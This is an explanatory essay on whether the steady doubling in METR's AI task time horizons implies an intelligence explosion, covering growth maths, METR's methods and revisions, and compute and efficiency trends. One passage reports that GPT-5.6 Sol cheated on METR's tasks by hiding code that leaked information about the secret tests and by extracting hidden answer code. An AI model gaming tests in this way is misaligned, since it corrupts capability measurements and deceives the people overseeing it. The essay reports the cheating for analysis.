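# Does a steady doubling of AI capability imply an intelligence explosion?

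## What a steady doubling is and what an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress take months or less. People who expect one often point to graphs on which some measure of AI capability doubles at regular intervals. The best-known graph tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

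### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the stretch in which that factor is two. If A0 is the quantity at the start and T is its doubling time, then after a time t the quantity is

A(t) = A0 · 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings in time t. When T is seven months, the quantity doubles 12/7 times in a year, or about 1.7, and so grows by a factor of about 3.3. In five years it doubles 60/7 times, or about 8.6, and grows by a factor of about 380. So if a model can do one-hour tasks today and the trend holds, its successors in five years will do tasks of roughly 380 hours, which is more than nine weeks of full-time work.

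The relative growth rate, meaning each month's growth as a share of the level already reached, stays at about 10.4 per cent throughout the five years. The absolute gains grow from 2.3 hours of added task length in the first year to about 264 in the fifth, but each year multiplies the task length by the same factor of 3.3.

A steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 100 hours to 200. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ A(t) = log₂ A0 + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T.

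On an ordinary axis, the same numbers look almost flat for a while and then turn sharply upwards. This bend, or "knee", is an artefact of the axis and doesn't mark an event. On a graph of all five years, the curve is still below a tenth of its final height at the end of year three, so growth seems to take off in year four. If the graph is cut off at the end of year three and stretched to fill the page, the curve is below a tenth of its new final height at the end of year one, and growth seems to take off in year two. Wherever the graph ends, the knee appears in roughly its last two years.

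Growth with a short doubling time is still exponential if the doubling time stays constant. If T were four months, the quantity would double fifteen times in five years, growing by a factor of about 33,000, and its logarithmic plot would still be a straight line, though steeper. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so even the logarithmic plot curves upwards. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Using such a formula doesn't require believing that the quantity will become infinite, since a hyperbola may fit well for a while and then fail before that date. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes it will.

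Whether AI capability doubles steadily also depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo scores, the standard ratings for chess players, have risen roughly in a straight line over time. An Elo score is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Task length has the advantage of a familiar unit, but going from one hour to two may not take the same advance in ability as going from 100 hours to 200.

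### Good's argument and what the term means now

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He had described the idea by 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. The argument usually quoted is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good adds that the first such machine would be the last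 invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of the argument is sound. A machine that is better than every human at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion requires each machine to build a better one, and as Ord observes, Good leaves that repetition implicit. He also gives no reason to think that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine adds some amount to the intelligence of its designers, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is then better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain. The argument also contains no dates or rates. Good separately forecast that such a machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

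Good's explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone. The term now refers to the speed of progress and no longer requires such a machine at the start. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 with OpenAI's chief scientist and Geoffrey Hinton among its authors, describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Part of the proposed mechanism is a larger research workforce. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. If those AI researchers build better successors, the effective workforce grows again.

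How much compression counts as an intelligence explosion is subjective. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls any exact threshold fairly arbitrary and doesn't set one. For example, if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, three years of progress is about five doublings. Compressing that progress into three months would require a doubling time of about eighteen days.

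As long as the doubling time stays at seven months, each year brings the same 1.7 doublings and no progress is compressed into less time, so the straight line is not in itself a sign of an explosion. By this measure, an explosion would appear as an upward bend in the logarithmic plot. The bend need not go on forever, because an explosion could be a shift from one steady doubling to a much faster one. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

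The supposed mechanism of an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, a term writers use in two senses. Ord applies it to any process in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon dwindle. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable.

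The difference matters when someone announces that recursive self-improvement has begun. In the wide sense, it plainly has. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that frontier companies were already using their best models to help build better ones. This is equally compatible with an explosion and with a modest, permanent gain in productivity like the one better programming languages brought. The wide sense is more useful for tracing how the feedback might grow, as long as readers don't take "recursive" to imply an explosion.

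### From the trend line to the explosion

To get from a steady doubling to an intelligence explosion, one needs a chain of claims:

1. Some measure of AI capability doubles at a steady rate.
2. The trend continues.
3. It continues far enough to reach AI systems that can do AI research.
4. Those systems raise the pace of AI research.
5. The gains outrun diminishing returns and bottlenecks, so that each round of improvement speeds up the next.
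6. All of this happens quickly, in months rather than decades.

The trend line is direct evidence for the first claim, but even for that it needs careful interpretation. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) warns that many readers overstate the precision of its measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. In the same note, METR reports that task length grew about sixfold over the preceding nine months, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced growth of about 2.4 times. So whether the doubling is steady also needs to be checked.

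The line is partial evidence for the second claim. Its past regularity is some reason to expect it to continue in the near future, which is why Toner and colleagues consider METR's trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. But real-world exponential growth is often the first part of an S-curve, which levels off at some ceiling, and the early part gives very little warning of this. In the standard equation for such a curve, the relative growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling the quantity has reached. A quantity at one-hundredth of its ceiling has lost only 1 per cent of its original growth rate, which noisy measurements would not reveal, yet it has fewer than seven doublings left. At seven months each, that is under four years. Whether a ceiling is near depends on which inputs have driven the growth and whether their supply can keep expanding, and the line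 contains no information about either.

The inference most often fails at the third claim, because the graph seems to support it directly. Toner and colleagues think highly automated AI research would require systems that reliably complete tasks taking humans several months or longer, and a few more years of steady doubling would produce numbers of that size. But they list other requirements too. Research tasks are often "messy": the specification is vague, the context is large, other people are involved and success is hard to measure. Researchers also keep learning on the job, which AI systems at the time could not do. The workshop report arranges the work of AI research on a ladder, from software engineering through running experiments to proposing ideas and finally setting direction, and reports no known benchmarks for the top two rungs.

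Ord considers the extreme case in which the time horizon becomes infinite. This would show that the system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, at any length. It might still lack creativity, or need far more data than a human to learn something new. Success on long tasks in the test is better evidence of an ability to do research than success on short ones, but we would need separate evidence that a system that can do those tasks can also do research.

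The fourth and fifth claims concern what happens once AI does a good part of the research. Toner and colleagues found that the experts often talked past one another because they pictured this process differently. In one picture, all the claims hold. AI starts by making researchers perhaps 20 per cent more productive, then automates more and more of the work, and the boost climbs to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In another, automation spreads just as far, but the research yields too little for the computing power and effort that go into it, and capabilities level off. In that case the fourth claim more or less holds but the fifth fails.

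Another group of experts expected some tasks to resist automation. The report names this picture after Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Automation might also keep uncovering new kinds of work that only humans can do, in which case progress could be very rapid but still depend on people.

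All of these pictures fit the same straight line up to now. GovAI takes the more explosive view, that the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, though it calls its evidence preliminary. The workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. Deciding between these pictures would take evidence about research itself, such as how much extra progress comes from extra researchers and how far AI labour can substitute for scarce computing power.

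The sixth claim, about speed, depends on how long each loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Ord notes that this time varies wildly between possible loops. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements early. A graph of capability over time does not show which of these loops would determine the overall speed.

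If any of these claims is false, the inference fails, though an explosion might still happen another way, such as through a sudden discovery that no trend pointed to. More data may not settle the question either. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion towards a finite date, although signs of increasing returns should count as some evidence for one. Toner and colleagues found the same difficulty among their experts, who drew different conclusions from models' poor performance at using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress considered it a bottleneck, while those who expected fast progress thought it was due to clumsy software that would soon be fixed.

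## How the seven-month doubling was measured

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) reported the seven-month doubling after testing models released between 2019 and 2025. Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model gets right. These scores are little use for comparing models over many years, because old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100 per cent on old ones. They therefore used human working time as a single scale for all the models.

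### Tasks and human working times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets. METR wrote 66 very short ones, called Software Atomic Actions, to measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step of a programmer's work and takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the solver identifies which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. In a typical task of about an hour, the solver writes a script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of difficult machine learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. A program scores every task.

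To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one person taking twice as long cancels out another taking half as long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks without human times.

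These lengths are rough. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the average leaves out the failures. If the people who failed would have needed longer than the rest, the recorded lengths are too short. But the contractors were new to the code they worked on, which biases the lengths upward. When METR gave contractors some problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's task lengths therefore estimate how long a competent newcomer would take.

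### From pass rates to a time horizon

These tasks require tools, so METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model use them and returns the results so that it can choose the next step. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench was the average score people reached in about eight hours.

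They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If t is the human length of a task, the model's probability of success is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

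The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Suppose the fit gives a model a horizon h of two hours and a β of 0.86. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the odds of success are (1/4)^0.86, or about 0.30, which is a probability of 23 per cent. The odds on a half-hour task are 4^0.86, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 per cent.

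The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) solves the equation for t:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4. With the values above, (1/4)^(1/0.86) is about 0.2, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

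A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which it posts new results, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

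### The line through the best models

Kwa and colleagues measured the 50% horizons of 12 frontier models, which were among the most capable at their release. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or between eleven and twelve doublings in about six years. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all 12 horizons against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months.

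The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. The researchers resampled the tasks and runs 10,000 times, refitted the line each time and measured how much the slope varied. The interval is narrower than the uncertainty in each model's horizon might suggest, because the models' errors are highly correlated. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI systems, every model's horizon would come out too long, which would raise the line without making it steeper.

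Errors in the human times also leave the seven-month doubling time unchanged, as long as they are proportionally the same at every task length. If every task really took a tenth of the time METR recorded, every horizon would be ten times too long, and AI would reach any given level 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months, later than the measurements suggest.

An error that changes with task length is more serious, because it alters the slope. Kwa and colleagues saw an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need. Horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, probably because the annotators underestimated times most for the easiest problems. This would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured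 growth too fast.

Other checks changed the estimate little. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, and different ways of weighting the tasks and fitting the curves gave similar slopes. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their horizons grew at a similar rate. When the researchers left out the very short tasks and looked only at models from 2023 onwards, growth was about 20% faster than over the full period, which they considered consistent with the long-run trend.

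The horizon of o3 was further above the steady-doubling trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the paper suggests that growth may have sped up in 2024. Only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 were available to check this.

### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measurements (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, faulty or easy to game, and revised 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured by then, and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

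Over the full series since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as on the old suite. From 2023 onwards it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 on the old suite. From 2024 onwards it was 89 days (METR gave no interval), compared with 109 on the old suite.

The new suite made recent progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were largely the same. METR's time horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This widened the gap between the two models from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers the new suite better overall.

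A correction in March removed a penalty on steep curves from the fitting procedure. The penalty had made every fitted curve too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data lie at task lengths where it usually succeeds, so a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so the corrected figures show somewhat slower recent growth than the January ones.

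The table shows the 50% horizons of some leading models. The first five values are from January, before the correction, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 is from after it. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's page in April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview only as a lower bound.

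| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
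| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

### Why the start date matters

The horizon's doubling time is 196 days when the line is fitted from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A constant growth rate would give about the same doubling time in each case, so the fall suggests that growth sped up. But a fit over a short period depends heavily on its start date and on a handful of models.

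METR measured the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version at 3.6. A trend line that starts in early 2023 includes those eight flat months, so it is less steep than one that starts in 2024.

Individual models can also affect the estimated doubling time. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, the horizon doubled in less than two months. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, it grew at a rate of one doubling every six months. It then more than doubled in the roughly ten weeks before Claude Opus 4.6 was released. These differences are mostly due to noise and the timing of releases, rather than to AI progress speeding up, slowing down and speeding up again within a year. Both also have some effect on a trend fitted to only a few models.

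The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same complaint about the confidence intervals. It notes that the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlaps substantially with GPT-4's, although the newer model was obviously more capable. The criticism is fair for short periods, but all the models face the same tasks, so much of the uncertainty in their horizons is shared. We can therefore be surer that one model is ahead of another than the overlapping intervals suggest.

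The faster growth since 2024 is probably real. It appeared on both versions of the suite, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's separate investigation of Anthropic also found faster recent progress on a different measure. The implications of the faster growth for the future are less clear, because at least three kinds of growth would produce a shorter doubling time in recent data.

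The faster pace could be a new steady rate or a temporary burst. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A company that spends little on it can increase that spending tenfold without a much larger budget. Once reinforcement learning accounts for much of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

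Growth could instead be superexponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 89 days and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first five doublings would take 89, 80, 72, 65 and 58 days, or about a year in total. This growth is hyperbolic, because the whole infinite series of doublings adds up to only 890 days. All the doublings after the first five would therefore fit into about another year and a half.

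A steady doubling time of 89 days gives 4.1 doublings in the first year, so the hyperbolic path is less than one doubling ahead after twelve months. That gap is much smaller than the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. A return to a seven-month doubling time would be easier to detect, because it would produce only 1.7 doublings in that year, but one or two new models still wouldn't be enough to show it.

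In 2025, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. This is good evidence about the period from 2019 to March 2025 but weak evidence about the present, because most of the models in the steepest stretch behind the 89-day figure came out later.

### The ceiling of the task suite

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually does and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. None of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. As Lee explains, this made it difficult to put an upper bound on the model's ability. As a result, the upper end of the interval is five and a half times the estimate, while the estimate is less than two and a half times the lower end.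 In a progress report that February, a month after releasing the new suite, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

METR's task lengths are also least reliable for the long tasks. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By METR's own analysis, about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. These overestimates make the measured trend steeper, because they lengthen the horizons of the newest models, which depend on those tasks, and have almost no effect on those of older models.

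Near the ceiling, results also depend more on the formula used to fit them. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% further out. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

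Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35 per cent. When METR used only the tasks it had never published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to a little over seven hours, because this excluded RE-Bench, a public benchmark on which the model scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR treats the scores as legitimate in its note. If they are, a few tasks had a large effect on the estimate. All these alternative estimates lie within the published interval, but most give shorter horizons for the latest models and so imply slower recent growth.

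In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The next month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented a different problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

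METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

None of these rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures skill at breaking the test. Leaving it out assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely if models cheat more when they are stuck. The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings. That is more than a year of progress if each doubling takes 89 days,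 and 32 months if each takes seven months. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors, so the trend helped to interpret the measurement when it should have been the other way round.

METR responded with a harder set of tests and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended work, on which models are weaker. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports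 that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Both articles say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later found for the period since 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between 131 days and the 89 days for the period since 2024.

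A rough check gives a similar answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has one of about 40 hours. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The two values come from different sets of tasks, and the first has a very wide interval, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, if the doubling time had kept shrinking after January, the new figure should have been below 89 days. The November result fits a steady doubling time of roughly three to four months better than a return to seven months or a continued decline.

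## What exponential growth in inputs buys in capability

While METR's time horizon was doubling every few months, the resources that companies put into AI models were growing exponentially. If the horizon grows because those resources do, its steady doubling can last only as long as companies keep multiplying them.

### The growth of the inputs

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

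Most of this growth came from higher spending. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in training compute. Counted in doublings, more than three quarters of the growth comes from larger budgets and the rest from better performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that the training compute of AI models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, also mostly because of higher spending.

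All rows of this table except the last are Epoch AI's estimates. Some doubling times were calculated from yearly growth rates, and some growth rates from doubling times.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
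| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
| Duration of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2.1 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency, various estimates | 3× to 60× | 2 to 8 months |

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. By November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI calculates from these records that the largest site's capacity doubles every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a doubling time of nine months for the leading AI supercomputers of earlier years. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt of electrical power, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI's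 *AI data centers* compares the power consumption of all AI computing to that of New York state.

Raw computing power may understate what the new chips can do, because running AI agents also depends on memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, an index of capacity for running agents that accounts for these factors grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

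Research staff cannot have grown nearly this fast. Frontier AI research still employs only thousands of people, so even if it had begun with a single researcher in 2020, its workforce would have grown by a smaller factor than training compute did.

### The same performance with less computation

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If researchers can match last year's best model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the most cited estimate, found that efficiency roughly tripled each year between 2012 and 2023. It fitted a formula in which each passing year has the same effect as a larger model and more data. The estimate covers pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

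Two other estimates are close to this one. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a calculation of threefold a year from the falling prices of open models. The agreement may be partly luck, because the threefold figure is based on the price of using models, not the cost of training them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year for the efficiency gain from better algorithms, with a range from 1 to 50. The range is wide because algorithms improved while computation grew, which makes their effects hard to separate. The paper uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share the same data and methods, so comparing small ones with large ones shows the effect of computation alone. Any historical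 improvement beyond that must come from better methods. In the LLaMA 2 family, extra computation helped a lot, which implies an efficiency gain of only fourfold a year. In the LLaMA 3.1 family it helped less, and the same calculation gave 20-fold.

The highest estimate, a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the threefold estimate, it includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. It also measures how fast developers catch up with performance that others have already reached. Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, for example because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. In a reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one commenter accepts a 16- to 26-fold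 fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but considers this an overestimate of algorithmic progress.

How much progress seems to come from better algorithms also depends on the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, points out that algorithms seem to contribute little when the target is easy, because extra computation soon brings old models up to it, and almost everything when the target is so hard that an old model might need an astronomical amount of computation to reach it.

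Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that efficiency is almost certainly improving several-fold a year, but that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data and relatively little from new algorithms. Good data costs money to collect or generate, so some of the apparent gain from better ideas may actually come from increased spending on data.

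Over three years, threefold annual growth produces a 27-fold gain, while 60-fold annual growth produces a 216,000-fold gain.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold and doubles every 2.4 months. If efficiency grows 60-fold, effective compute grows 300-fold and doubles every 1.5 months. On any of these estimates, effective compute has grown faster than METR's horizon.

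### From computation to prediction error

Scaling laws describe how a model improves as its developers use more computation. They usually measure improvement by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In its simplest form, the law is

L(C) = a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and α are constants. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an α of about 0.05 for models whose size suits their computing budget. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by 11 per cent again. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much. At fivefold growth a year, that takes almost nine years.

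Even this formula is too generous, because it implies that the loss can fall to zero. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a later version by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training data. A, B, α, β and E are constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is not perfectly predictable. As a model improves, E makes up a larger share of its loss, so multiplying the inputs by the same factor reduces the total loss by a smaller percentage.

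A small cut in prediction error can still make a big difference to what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. It then has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving the chance of a mistake to 0.5 per cent doubles that length to 138 steps. Real models notice and correct some of their mistakes, and no accepted formula converts loss into an error rate on software tasks. But the example helps to explain how the horizon could grow from seconds to many hours while, by the simple formula, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute would cut the loss by only 37 per cent.

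The horizon may also follow a power law, growing in proportion to C^γ. Exponential growth in computation would then produce exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time equal to that of computation divided by γ. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months and the horizon every seven, γ would be about 0.74. *METR Time Horizons* cites research in which computation and horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year, which would put γ near 1. Neither value shows the effect of computation alone, because algorithms were improving at the same time.

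### One record on three scales

Loss is only one way to measure a model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, summarises a model's results on many benchmarks in a single number. As Epoch AI explains, it uses 41 benchmarks and compares their difficulty wherever the same models have taken more than one of them. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that

score = σ(s · (c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same logistic curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of c, d and s that best reproduce all the known scores. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

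A single number hides some differences between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

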